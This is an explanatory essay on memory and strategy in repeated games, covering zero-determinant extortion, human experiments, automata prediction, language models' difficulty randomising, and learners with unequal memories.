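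An equaliser gives Y no reason to prefer one move to another. But X could vary the score it assigns to reward Y for whatever X likes. Press and Dyson suggest basing Y's score on some arbitrary property of Y's last 1,000 moves, so that an adapting Y would drift towards that property. X would have to vary the score slowly, because it can judge Y's play only from averages, and it would need a record of those 1,000 moves. A longer memory could therefore widen X's influence, even though fixing Y's score takes only one round of memory.

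### Why an adapting opponent gives in

Press and Dyson's claim about extortion can be broken down as follows:

1. X plays an extortionate strategy and never changes it.
2. Y keeps adjusting its own strategy to raise its own score, and cares about nothing else.
3. Y earns the most against X by always cooperating.
4. Y's adjustments eventually lead it to do so.

If all this holds, an X with an extortion factor of three ends up earning 3.73 a round, more than it would from mutual cooperation.

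Y does best by always cooperating. This follows from the algebra, since anything that helps Y helps X three times as much, and both scores peak when Y cooperates fully. In simulations, Press and Dyson had X extort by a factor of five while Y made small changes that raised its own score. In all ten runs they show, and in many more that they tried, Y reached the maximum, with 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. They think this is likely to hold in general for the usual payoffs but have not proved it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), AI agents trained against simple learners arrived at similar extortionate strategies.

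Press and Dyson call this player "evolutionary". Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak object in the online discussion that evolution happens to populations, and that such players "don't evolve but adapt".

Press and Dyson argue that the game becomes an ultimatum game if Y has a theory of mind and so realises that X may change its strategy too. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Here the proposal is the extortion factor, which Y accepts by cooperating or rejects by defecting. Rejection leaves both with a surplus of zero. With a factor of three, Y loses 0.91 a round by rejecting, and X loses 2.73. If X then offers fair terms, Y earns 3 a round, which is 1.09 more than by giving in. Y would therefore recover the losses from six rounds of refusal in about five rounds of fair terms, so refusing can easily be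 worthwhile if X is likely to respond.

But if X has left its strategy running and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, Y gains nothing by refusing. Y's best option is then to give in, however well it understands the situation. They advise X to go to lunch if Y merely adapts, and otherwise to stay and watch for signs of refusal.

Shulman's *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) offers a way to describe this behavior without attributing minds to the players. If Y defects for a hundred rounds to change X's behavior and then gives in, Y can be said to follow a single strategy with a very long memory. One round of memory is enough to enforce extortion but not to bargain over it, because Y has to keep track of how long it has been refusing and X has to notice.

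Press proposes a deal for two players who both know about these strategies. Each sets the other's score to 3, and if one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither gains by cheating, since neither controls its own score. The deal takes more than one round of memory, because each player has to monitor an average score.

### The advantage of holding still

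In the basic case, X comes out ahead because Y adjusts and X does not, rather than because of memory. Y may remember as much as X or far more, and it could use the same strategy against X. Each would then force its own surplus to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund separated the two factors in a simulation of hosts and the symbionts living inside them, modeled as two populations playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later adopted extortionate strategies and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus, without having a longer memory than the symbionts.

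X needs a fixed strategy that rewards Y for cooperating. Always defecting is a fixed strategy, but it gives Y no reason to cooperate. X must also stick to its strategy, which is hard because once Y always cooperates, X could earn 5 a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting. If X switches, an adapting Y will stop cooperating. How one player can commit to a strategy and convince the other of that commitment is a separate problem.

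### Extortioners in a population

In the same online discussion, the writer William Poundstone took the paper to mean that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all", contrary to the lesson of Axelrod's tournaments. Shulman admired the mathematics but thought this reading was wrong. Tit-for-tat succeeded in those tournaments by earning high scores with many partners, whereas an extortioner does well against a single opponent who adapts. An extortioner facing tit-for-tat ends up in mutual defection.

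Shulman cites a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran with about twenty strategies. A strategy that extorted by a factor of two came second in matches won but second to last in total points. Always defecting came first in wins and last in points. A reader replied that another zero-determinant strategy had beaten tit-for-tat on points in that tournament. Shulman agreed, but noted that this strategy was generous and the criticism was aimed at extortionate ones.

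Extortion is also harder to sustain in an evolving population, because a strategy that does well spreads and its users increasingly meet each other. Two extortioners earn only 1 each. Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found a similar problem for equalisers. They tested one that holds every opponent to 2 and earns 2.45 against win-stay lose-shift, so it wins every match between them. But two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two equalisers earn 2 each. Win-stay lose-shift therefore has the higher average in any mixture of the two strategies, and in simulations with 1,024 players it drove the equaliser to extinction.

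Adami and Hintze calculate that zero-determinant players who can recognise each other and cooperate among themselves would displace players who always defect once they made up more than 20% of the population. The threshold would rise to 69% if their rivals could also recognise their own kind. Recognition could rely on a visible tag, or on a memory long enough to identify a strategy from its moves. Adami and Hintze therefore dispute Press and Dyson's statement that the player with the shorter memory sets the rules. The theorem still holds, because it concerns one match against a given opponent, but in a population long-memory players also meet each other, and their memory can help them in those matches. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), by Knight, Harper and colleagues, describes an example from a tournament of 204 strategies,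 in which the best performers exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, which no memory-one strategy can do.

In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of a single population, extortion was never the most common strategy, but it helped populations escape from universal defection. Extortioners do no worse than defectors when they meet defectors, so they can spread by chance, and win-stay lose-shift can then replace them. Extortion lasted only in populations of about ten or fewer, where doing better than a neighbour matters more than getting a high payoff.

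The zero-determinant strategies that do thrive are generous. With a generous strategy, X keeps its average score below the 3 points of mutual cooperation by a fixed multiple of Y's shortfall. If the multiple is two and Y averages 2.8, X averages 2.6. X therefore never outscores Y. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players limited to zero-determinant strategies. The populations began with extortion and evolved towards generosity. In simulations that allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

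Generosity has to be moderate to be robust in this sense. In a large population, the player's shortfall can be at most about twice the opponent's, or some other strategy will have a better than random chance of taking over. This limit comes from an analysis in which payoffs only weakly affect which strategies spread, and it holds against rivals with any length of memory.

### Opponents who refuse to bend

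Population results have little bearing on two agents who deal only with each other. For that setting, Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse the roles in Press and Dyson's argument, so that Y keeps its strategy fixed and X adapts. They call Y's strategy "unbending" if X earns less the larger the extortion factor it chooses, which means X scores highest by being fair.

Generous strategies have this property. Suppose Y keeps its own score twice as far below 3 as X's, while X keeps its own score χ times as far above 1 as Y's. Each player enforces a linear relation between the two scores, and the scores must satisfy both. X therefore earns (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1), which is 3 if X is fair (χ = 1), 2.33 if χ = 2, 2.2 if χ = 3 and about 2.05 if χ = 10.

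Holding firm lowers Y's own score, though. Against an extortion factor of three, Y earns 1.4 per round, when giving in would earn it 1.91. If X never adjusts, Y loses about half a point every round and gets nothing in return. Unbending strategies are therefore consistent with Press and Dyson's result, and they show that either player can benefit from refusing to adjust. Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt at different speeds, with Press and Dyson's fixed extortioner at one extreme and a fixed unbending player at the other. They report that even fast-learning unbending players can bring about fairness, provided they remain partly unbending. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) applies the idea to simulated populations in which players can meet only their neighbours. In those simulations, the share of unbending players stayed almost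 constant as extortioners raised their demands.

Chen and Fu found another weakness. Extortion can backfire if a round in which only one player cooperates earns the pair less than mutual defection does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such a round earns the pair more, 5 points against 2. But suppose the payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, and X extorts by a factor of two against Y, who plays win-stay lose-shift. X then averages −0.45 and Y averages −0.23. X has enforced its ratio exactly, but as a result it loses twice as much as Y.

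### Experiments with people

People may not adapt in the way the theory assumes. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two were generous, with matching factors. The students did not know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Against every program, they could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

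As noted earlier, extortion outscored its opponents but earned less than generosity:

| Program | Cents per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate (factor 3) | 19.2 |
| Mildly extortionate (factor 1.5) | 20.8 |
| Mildly generous | 23.5 |
| Strongly generous | 23.7 |

Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate strategies and 67.7% against generous ones. Judging by their total earnings, they made about 13 cents a round against the most extortionate strategy and about 28 cents against the most generous.

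Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortion it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could be due to chance. Sixty rounds may have been too few to work out how a randomising program behaves, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. A third of the students facing extortion did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds, which Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski regard as costly punishment. Against the strongest extortion, cooperating 10% less cost a student 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants also said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses the data and also casts doubt on the idea that people adapt only to raise their own payoff.

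Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reran the test with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the number of rounds and whether the students knew that the opponent was a fixed computer program. Each combination of program, length and information had 32 participants. The program that earned more was:

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
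|---|---|---|
| Students did not know | Generous | Generous |
| Students knew | No significant difference | Extortionate |

In the long games with informed students, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both (68% and 65%), so the program that took the larger share earned more. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, slightly more than mutual cooperation would have earned but well short of the theoretical 3.73.

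The two experiments are consistent. In the condition closest to the original, with 60 rounds and students who did not know what they were facing, Wang and colleagues also found that generosity earned more. Extra time alone did not help the extortioner, since uninformed students cooperated with it less as the 500 rounds went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness when they deal with a machine, and then need time to discover that cooperation pays.

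There is another possible explanation. A student told that the opponent is "a fixed computer program" learns both that it is a machine and that it will not change. Knowing that it will not change makes refusal pointless, even for someone who resents the terms. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would respond the same way to a human with a fixed strategy, but their experiment cannot answer this.

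People also try to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players, and came out ahead only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus. Even so, their partners' defections did not make them more cooperative.

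Extortion did pay in the experiment mentioned earlier in which one participant could replace a partner, because partners who refused the terms risked losing their place in the game. According to *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, participants with the power to replace a partner earned 27.1 cents a round if they extorted and 22.1 if they did not. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents.

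## Where extra memory pays: predicting an opponent whose strategy is unknown

Extra memory can help Y a lot if Y does not know X's strategy. In matching pennies, let Y be the player who wins when the coins match, so Y gains a point whenever it predicts X's move. Suppose X follows a deterministic rule that depends on the outcomes of the last k rounds. Y can learn the rule by keeping a table with a row for each possible sequence of k outcomes. A round has four possible outcomes, so the table has 4ᵏ rows. Y has to guess the first time a sequence comes up, but it then records X's move and predicts correctly whenever that sequence recurs.

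After the first k rounds, Y guesses wrong at most once per row. That is at most 4 times if X looks back one round and 1,024 times if X looks back five, so Y eventually wins every round. Even if Y lost 1,024 times in a game of 10,000 rounds, it would average about 0.8 points a round. If X instead tosses a fair coin in every round, the table gives Y no advantage.

Y can do better than the table if its context narrows down the rules X might be following. *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (Neyman and Okada, 2009) uses a predictor that starts with every rule X might be following, predicts the move that most of them prescribe, and crosses off the rules that turn out wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. If X may use any rule that looks back k rounds,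 there are 2^(4ᵏ) possible rules, so the limit is 4ᵏ mistakes, the same as for the table. But if Y knows that X uses one of 1,000 particular rules, it makes at most nine mistakes, even if those rules look back 100 rounds.

### The premise that fails

The theorem that extra memory gains nothing holds for each rule X might use, but Y has to know which rule it is facing. Suppose X tosses a coin before the game to choose between two rules: always copy Y's last move, or always do the opposite. With at most one round of memory, Y can win every round against either rule, by always showing the same face against the copier and by alternating against the contrarian.

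But if Y remembers only the last round, it cannot win every round against both. After a round in which both players showed heads, Y should show heads again if X is the copier and tails if X is the contrarian, and that round looks the same in both cases. If Y also remembers its own move from the round before, it can see whether X copied that move, and it wins every round from then on.

In their proof, Press and Dyson factor the probability of X's next move out of the sum over older histories, because it is the same for all of them. This step works for the copier and the contrarian separately. But if Y doesn't know which one it faces, older rounds are evidence of which it is, so the probability of X's next move changes with them. X's coin toss before the game works like a long memory, because its result affects every later round.

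### Randomising once or in every round

Game theorists have worked out how much more memory than X a player needs to profit from such predictions. Most of their results assume that X draws a deterministic strategy at random at the start and that "no randomization takes place afterwards" (Bavly and Peretz, 2019, *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*). If X could toss a fresh coin in every round, it would need only a single-state automaton to break even in matching pennies. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, therefore calls the zero-sum theory of automata that can randomise in every round "trivial".

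Many computer programs randomise only once, when they pick a number called the seed, and a pseudorandom number generator calculates everything else from it. With a 128-bit seed there are at most 2¹²⁸ possible sequences, so the predictor that crosses off rules would make no more than 128 mistakes. But it would have to check an astronomical number of seeds, so X is protected by the amount of computation Y would need, not by the limits of Y's memory. The theorems leave out this computation. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing one, and studies only the first.

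### How much larger Y's automaton must be

Ben-Porath's paper, which appeared in a journal in 1993, measures a player's capacity by the number of states in its automaton. If X has n states, the two main results for zero-sum games are:

- If Y has Q(n) states, with Q(n) at least n, and ln Q(n)/n goes to zero as n grows, the average payoff goes to the minimax value of the stage game. This covers every polynomial, so having n² or n¹⁰ states gains Y nothing in the limit.
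- If Y has more than about exp(c × n × ln n) states, for some constant c, it can hold X to what X could guarantee if Y saw each move in advance. In matching pennies, Y then wins every round after some point.

To see why a polynomial advantage is too small, suppose X tosses 1,000 coins before the game, writes down the results and plays through the list repeatedly. This takes 1,000 states. Y has 1,000², or a million. Whatever Y has learned from earlier passes, it begins each new pass in one of its million states, and that state determines how it will guess during the pass. From any given state, the chance of getting at least 600 of the 1,000 tosses right is about one in seven billion. The chance that at least one of Y's million states does this well on X's list is therefore less than one in 7,000. A million states can store only about 20 bits, enough to record 20 of the tosses. To record all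 1,000, Y needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

Ben-Porath's second result uses an automaton that first identifies X's automaton and then plays the best reply to it. Against a ten-state X, this takes more than 10²⁴ states. Neyman found a method that needs fewer states, a number exponential in n, the number of states X has. Y stores many random guesses at X's next n moves and tries them in turn, switching to the next guess as soon as one is wrong. Eventually Y predicts all n moves correctly. Because X has only n states, by the end of those moves it has been in some state twice. If Y picks the right point to go back to and repeats its moves from there, X repeats the same loop forever and Y wins every time. Y chooses that point at random, so it may need several successful guesses before it picks the right one.

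In matching pennies, a player needs close to 2ⁿ states to fully predict an opponent with n states. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that a player with about 1.999ⁿ states already does nearly as well, so performance doesn't jump at 2ⁿ. In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) proves that an automaton needs at least about 2ⁿ states to win all but finitely many rounds against every n-state opponent, but notes that more general versions of the paper's main results already existed.

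The number of states is a misleading way to compare computer programs, because an exponential gap in states can take little memory to close. A file of 1,000 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, so an agent that keeps a written record of 1,000 coin tosses is already exponentially larger than the X in the example.

### How many more rounds Y must remember

The results are similar for players who differ in how many rounds they remember. Neyman reports a 1988 theorem by Ehud Lehrer for an X who remembers n rounds and a Y who remembers m(n). If log m(n)/n goes to zero as n grows, Y gains nothing in the limit. In the proof, X plays a randomly drawn cycle of moves that is longer than Y's memory. X can keep its place by remembering its last n moves, as long as no run of n moves occurs twice in the cycle. If X goes by its own moves alone, the cycle can be up to 2ⁿ rounds long (32 rounds for n =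 5, more than a million for n = 20).

Neyman and Okada give Y a perfect memory of the game and let X's memory grow as the game goes on. In matching pennies, if X's memory in round t stays below about half of log₂ t, Y can predict X almost all the time in the long run. If X's memory stays above about twice log₂ t, X can break even.

| Round t | Half of log₂ t | Twice log₂ t |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 |
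| 1 million | 10 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 15 | 60 |

The theorems are about growth rates in an endless game, so the figures are only a guide. A player who remembers 40 rounds out of a million uses 0.004% of the record, and that fraction shrinks towards zero as the game continues. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) improved on both Lehrer's result and this one with an explicit formula for the limiting payoff in terms of the stage game, the length of the repeated game and how much each player remembers.

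A much smaller difference can matter if X cannot randomise even once. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala (2007), in *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality*, study players who fix their whole sequence of moves in advance and never observe each other. Suppose X repeats a five-round cycle of two heads and three tails, and Y knows this. If Y can also play a five-round cycle, it matches X every time. If Y's cycles can have at most four rounds, each move in its cycle faces each of X's five moves equally often, so Y's best option is to always show tails, which wins 60% of the time. Renault and colleagues also find that, for players with limited recall, one more round of memory than the opponent is enough to bring X close to breaking even when both memories are long.

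### Five rounds against thousands

A million-token context window holds about 50,000 rounds, far more than the 1,024 situations that a rule looking back five rounds can distinguish, so an agent with such a window could learn any deterministic rule of that kind. A rule that looks back 20 rounds can distinguish about a trillion situations. If an opponent uses such a rule to play a cycle of a million rounds, the agent's window never holds more than a twentieth of the cycle.

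The interaction also has to last long enough. In a game of 100 rounds, most of the 1,024 rows would stay empty. Neyman proves that even an opponent with unlimited memory has no advantage in the limit if the game is shorter than a certain exponential function of X's recall. Automata become predictable sooner. There are at most 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ automata with n states in matching pennies, so the predictor that crosses off rules makes no more than 76 mistakes against a ten-state X. According to Neyman and Spencer, a sufficiently large Y can exploit X fully if the number of rounds grows faster than n log n. Neyman conjectures that Y gains nothing if the number of rounds grows more slowly than that.

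Real agents are more likely to have loose habits than strict rules. Suppose X shows heads 60% of the time. Y can earn 0.2 points a round by always showing heads once it notices the habit. Five rounds don't help much, because X has a 68% chance of showing heads at least three times, and a fair coin has a 50% chance. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 100 rounds. If X's habit depends on the outcome of the last round, Y needs about 100 examples of each of the four outcomes. If it depends on the last five outcomes, there are 1,024 possible sequences, so Y needs about 100,000 rounds even if all of them come up equally often. An agent that sees thousands of rounds can therefore learn simple habits that an agent with five would miss, but not complicated ones.

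### Two players against one

With three players, extra memory can help even when the gap in memory is much smaller than exponential. Bavly and Peretz describe a version of matching pennies in which player 3 loses a point whenever all three coins show the same face. If players 1 and 2 toss their coins independently, player 3 loses a quarter of the time. If they could always match each other's coins without player 3 knowing which face they would show, player 3 would lose half the time.

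Players 1 and 2 cannot communicate, but they may be able to coordinate through their moves. Peretz showed in 2013 that two players who each remember k rounds can come close to playing a cycle of 2k rounds in which their coins always agree. To an observer who sees only their last few moves, fewer than 2k, each new pair looks like a fresh coin toss. Player 3 can partly overcome this by using its own moves to record what it has seen, but players 1 and 2 can see those moves too.

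The main theorem in Bavly and Peretz's paper puts a limit on such coordination. If the other two players remember k rounds and player 3 remembers m, the average correlation between the other two's moves, as player 3 sees them, is at most proportional to k/m. In the limit, player 3 is therefore safe from coordination if its memory grows faster than in proportion to theirs. Remembering ten or a hundred times as much isn't enough in every game. The extra memory protects player 3 without requiring it to predict either opponent fully.

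### When a test costs more than one round

Y loses only one round by guessing wrong in matching pennies, but can lose far more in other games. Suppose X and Y have both cooperated for 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If X cooperates unconditionally, Y could earn 5 a round by defecting. But if X is playing grim, a single defection would reduce Y's payoff from 3 a round to 1 for the rest of the game.

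Y's long record does not help, because X would have produced the same record whether it was playing grim or cooperating unconditionally. Y can find out which only by defecting. If q is the probability that X cooperates unconditionally, defecting earns Y an average of 5q + (1 − q) per round in a very long game, which is more than 3 only if q is above 1/2. If the alternative were tit-for-tat instead of grim, Y would lose only one point by testing X, because Y could defect once and then go back to cooperating. A longer record is useful only if it contains a defection, perhaps one that Y made by mistake or one that another player made against X.

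Predicting X's moves can also improve Y's bargaining position. The range of equilibria in the folk theorem depends on what each player can guarantee alone, and prediction lowers what X can guarantee and raises what Y can. Neyman and Spencer show that the range shifts accordingly once Y's automaton is exponentially larger than X's. But prediction doesn't change the range in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player can guarantee 1 by always defecting, even if the opponent predicts it.

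The advantage matters in games where a player needs to be unpredictable. Suppose a buyer's agent inspects a quarter of deliveries. If it inspects every fourth one, a supplier's agent that remembers the last few inspections can lower the quality of the other three. If the buyer's agent decides at random each time, remembering past inspections doesn't help the supplier's agent.

Larger memories on both sides can also destroy cooperation. If two players know that a prisoner's dilemma will end after T rounds, standard theory predicts that they will defect throughout. Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium if T is large enough and both players are automata whose numbers of states lie between a small power of T and a large one. Part of the reason is that an automaton needs about T states to count to the last round, although the result also covers automata larger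 than that. If both automata have exponentially many states in T, the memory limit no longer matters and the players again defect throughout.

### One strategy for several opponents

Y faces the same kind of uncertainty if it has to use one strategy against several known opponents. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019), Glynatsi and Knight drew random pairs of memory-one opponents for the prisoner's dilemma. For each pair, they found the memory-one strategy with the highest average score against both opponents and compared it with the best version of Gambler, a strategy that uses both players' last moves and the opponent's first two moves. In 152 trials, Gambler never did worse, and it often did better.

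The extra memory would have gained nothing in a long game against either opponent alone. When Gambler could be facing either of the two, the opening moves give it a lasting clue to which one it is playing. The clue is unreliable because the opponents choose their moves partly by chance, but it still helped. Glynatsi and Knight found both strategies by numerical search, so the size of the gain is approximate.

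One round of memory is sometimes enough to tell opponents apart. Suppose Y must play against both an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat. Y can begin by defecting and defect again only after a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated. Against the unconditional cooperator, Y then defects every round and earns 5 each time. Against tit-for-tat, both defect in the second round, Y cooperates alone in the third, and from the fourth round on both cooperate and earn 3 a round. These are the best long-run payoffs available against each opponent. Y doesn't need to remember which opponent it is playing, because it can always tell from the last round. One round isn't enough to tell the copier from the contrarian, because successful play looks the same against both.

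Glynatsi and Knight also checked whether the best memory-one replies to 1,000 pairs of opponents were extortionate. Some came close, but many did not. This fits the tournament results described earlier, in which the most successful players treated weak and strong opponents differently.

Knowing which opponents are common can also help. Glynatsi and Knight simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and let one type of player recalculate its memory-one strategy as the mix of players changed. That type's chance of taking over the population was about 4% higher on average than without the updates, and 25% higher in some cases. Its memory of past rounds was no longer than before, so the gain came from context, in this case information about the current mix of players.

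### Whether language models can randomise

Randomising well in every round would protect an agent from being predicted, but language models seem to be bad at it. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gave models a one-round version of matching pennies with asymmetric payoffs, so the best mix is not half heads and half tails. The models could work out the right probabilities but did not follow them when choosing their moves.

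Yang and Zhang then presented almost the same game as a contest between a startup and the dominant company in its market. The models were much less likely to look for a mixed strategy. They tried to reason about what the other side would think, and their choices became erratic. Erratic choices may still be exploitable, because an opponent that sees enough of them can learn which move is more common in which situation. An opponent that had met many copies of the same model could know this before the first round.

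A model can fail because it doesn't recognise that it should randomise, or because it can't produce random choices. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tests the decision to randomise separately, using a game based on Tian Ji's horse race, a Chinese story about two owners who choose the order in which their horses run. In equilibrium, players should choose as randomly as possible. Weaker models played more or less deterministically whatever the prompt. Stronger models randomised more when prompted, especially if the prompt stated that uniform random play was the equilibrium.

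Both studies date from 2025, so they tested older models than those now in use. An agent that can run code can get random numbers from a program, but it still has to recognise that it needs them. In the horse-race game, even strong models stopped randomising when they faced weaker opponents and exploited their patterns instead. That earns more against an opponent who never changes, but it makes the stronger model predictable too, and an opponent who notices can exploit it.

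## When both sides learn but one remembers more

In most of the results so far, at least one player's strategy stayed fixed during the game. When both players keep revising their strategies, the one with the longer memory often earns less than the other.

This is surprising because a longer memory only adds options. A player who remembers both moves of the last round can use every strategy open to a player who remembers only the opponent's move, and many more. Against a fixed opponent, the best strategy in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. But a learner still has to find that strategy, and an opponent who is also learning changes its play in the meantime.

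### Three kinds of learner

Schmid and colleagues compare three kinds of player in the donation game. A memory-one player's strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, and a reactive player's strategy has two. An unconditional player remembers nothing, and its strategy has one.

At each step of the simulation, one of the two players, picked at random, draws a new strategy at random from its own set. It compares what the new strategy and the old one would earn against the opponent's current strategy, and switches with probability

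1 / (1 + e^(−β × (new payoff − old payoff))).

The strength of selection, β, determines how much payoffs matter. With β = 100, a player almost never accepts a strategy that would lower its payoff by 0.1 a round, but it accepts one that would lower its payoff by 0.01 about 27% of the time.

With b = 1, c = 0.2 and β = 100, the players earned the following averages over a billion steps. Each would have earned 0.8 under full cooperation.

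| | Against memory-one | Against reactive | Against unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-one player earns | 0.478 | 0.377 | 0.240 |
| Reactive player earns | 0.402 | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| Unconditional player earns | 0.177 | 0.138 | 0.040 |

The memory-one player beats the unconditional player but loses to the reactive player by 0.377 to 0.402. Remembering its own last move doesn't raise its payoff either, since it would have earned slightly more against the reactive player (0.382) by being reactive too.

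At a cost of 0.5, the reactive player earns 0.142 against a memory-one player, which is more than it would earn if both were reactive (0.114) or both were memory-one (0.135). The difference in memory therefore benefits the player who remembers less.

### Why the smaller set often wins

Schmid and colleagues' explanation is that players with simpler strategies find extreme behaviour more easily. When cooperation is costly or keeps breaking down, a player needs to be able to stop cooperating quickly. If the opponent always defects, an unconditional player's rate of cooperation is the one probability it draws, so one draw in ten gives a rate below 10%. A reactive player has the same odds, because only its response to defection matters. A memory-one player's rate depends on two probabilities, those of cooperating after it cooperated alone and after both players defected, and only one draw in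 18 brings that rate below 10%.

To test this explanation, Schmid and colleagues changed how players draw strategies. In one version, every player drew four numbers, and players with less memory averaged them, which made their strategies less extreme. The memory-one players then did better at every cost value. In another version, the players with less memory used the most extreme of their numbers instead of the average, and shorter memory was again an advantage. That advantage also grew when players could keep searching until they found an improvement, apparently because memory-one players tended to find only small improvements.

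The handicap therefore comes from having to find a strategy by chance, rather than from remembering more. There is less reason to expect it in a player who could work out its best reply directly.

The outcome also depends on the strength of selection. Schmid and colleagues tried costs from 0.1 to 0.9 and counted which kind of player won the most pairings with the other two:

| β | Chance of accepting a loss of 0.1 a round | Most wins |
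|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | Unconditional at every cost |
| 10 | 27% | Unconditional at every cost |
| 100 | 0.005% | Reactive at every cost |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | Memory-one at a cost of 0.1, reactive from 0.2 upwards |

When selection is weak, players often abandon good strategies by accident, so cooperation is hard to sustain even when its cost is low. A longer memory helps only if the cost of cooperation is low and players reliably reject worse strategies. With a selection strength of β = 100, memory-one players beat unconditional players when the cost of cooperation was 0.4 or less, and lost to them when it was 0.5 or more. In further simulations with β = 10, memory-one players also beat players who remembered two rounds.

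### Choosing a memory as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players could choose their kind of memory before they started learning. With a cost of 0.5 and β = 100, they would face these payoffs:

| | B is memory-one | B is reactive |
|---|---|---|
| A is memory-one | A gets 0.135, B gets 0.135 | A gets 0.091, B gets 0.142 |
| A is reactive | A gets 0.142, B gets 0.091 | A gets 0.114, B gets 0.114 |

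The choice between being reactive and being memory-one is itself a prisoner's dilemma, which Schmid and colleagues call a memory dilemma. Each player earns more by being reactive, whatever the other chooses, but both earn more if both are memory-one than if both are reactive. They also model a population in which the kinds of player that earn more than average become more common, and at this cost the reactive players take over.

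At lower costs, the result can depend on the initial mix of players. In a population of only memory-one and reactive players, the payoffs imply that the memory-one players take over if their initial share exceeds about 6% at a cost of 0.2, 36% at 0.3 and 83% at 0.4.

Schmid and colleagues found memory dilemmas in many other versions of the prisoner's dilemma. They found the reverse in some games where cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In those games, pairs with short memories earned the most, but players with longer memories could still take over.

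### When remembering one's own move leads to generosity

Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021), in *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning*, also found that reactive learners can exploit memory-one learners, but for a different reason. In their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players raise their own payoff through repeated small changes to their strategies rather than drawing strategies at random. Against a fixed opponent, the memory-one learner improved more slowly than the reactive one but ended with a higher payoff. When the two learned against each other from 10,000 random starting points, the reactive player sometimes exploited the memory-one player, but never the reverse.

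When exploitation occurs, the strategies cycle around a point where the players behave as follows:

- The reactive player cooperates a quarter of the time after the other cooperates, and never after the other defects.
- The memory-one player always cooperates after it alone defected, cooperates 60% of the time after both defected, and never cooperates after it alone cooperated.

At this point the reactive player earns 2.5 a round and the memory-one player earns 1, no more than it would get from mutual defection. But the memory-one player has no reason to become less generous. If it cooperates after a round of mutual defection, it loses 1 point but has a one-in-four chance of gaining 4 in the next round, when the reactive player may cooperate. On average it breaks even, while the reactive player earns 5 each time it defects against a cooperator. A reactive player couldn't limit its generosity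 to rounds that follow mutual defection, because it doesn't take its own last move into account.

Fujimoto and Kaneko find this kind of exploitation only if T + S is greater than R + P, as it is here (5 + 0 > 3 + 1). Schmid and colleagues cite the result as a sign that their own doesn't depend on the learning rule. The player with less memory can win in both models, but for different reasons. In the donation game, T + S always equals R + P, so generosity of this kind can't explain what Schmid and colleagues found.

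### Temporary exploitation in zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, a learner with a longer memory can exploit one with a shorter memory, but the gain doesn't last. In *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium in Learning* (2023), Fujimoto, Kaito Ariu and Kenshi Abe found that this exploitation pushes both players towards equilibrium, where each earns only the minimax value.

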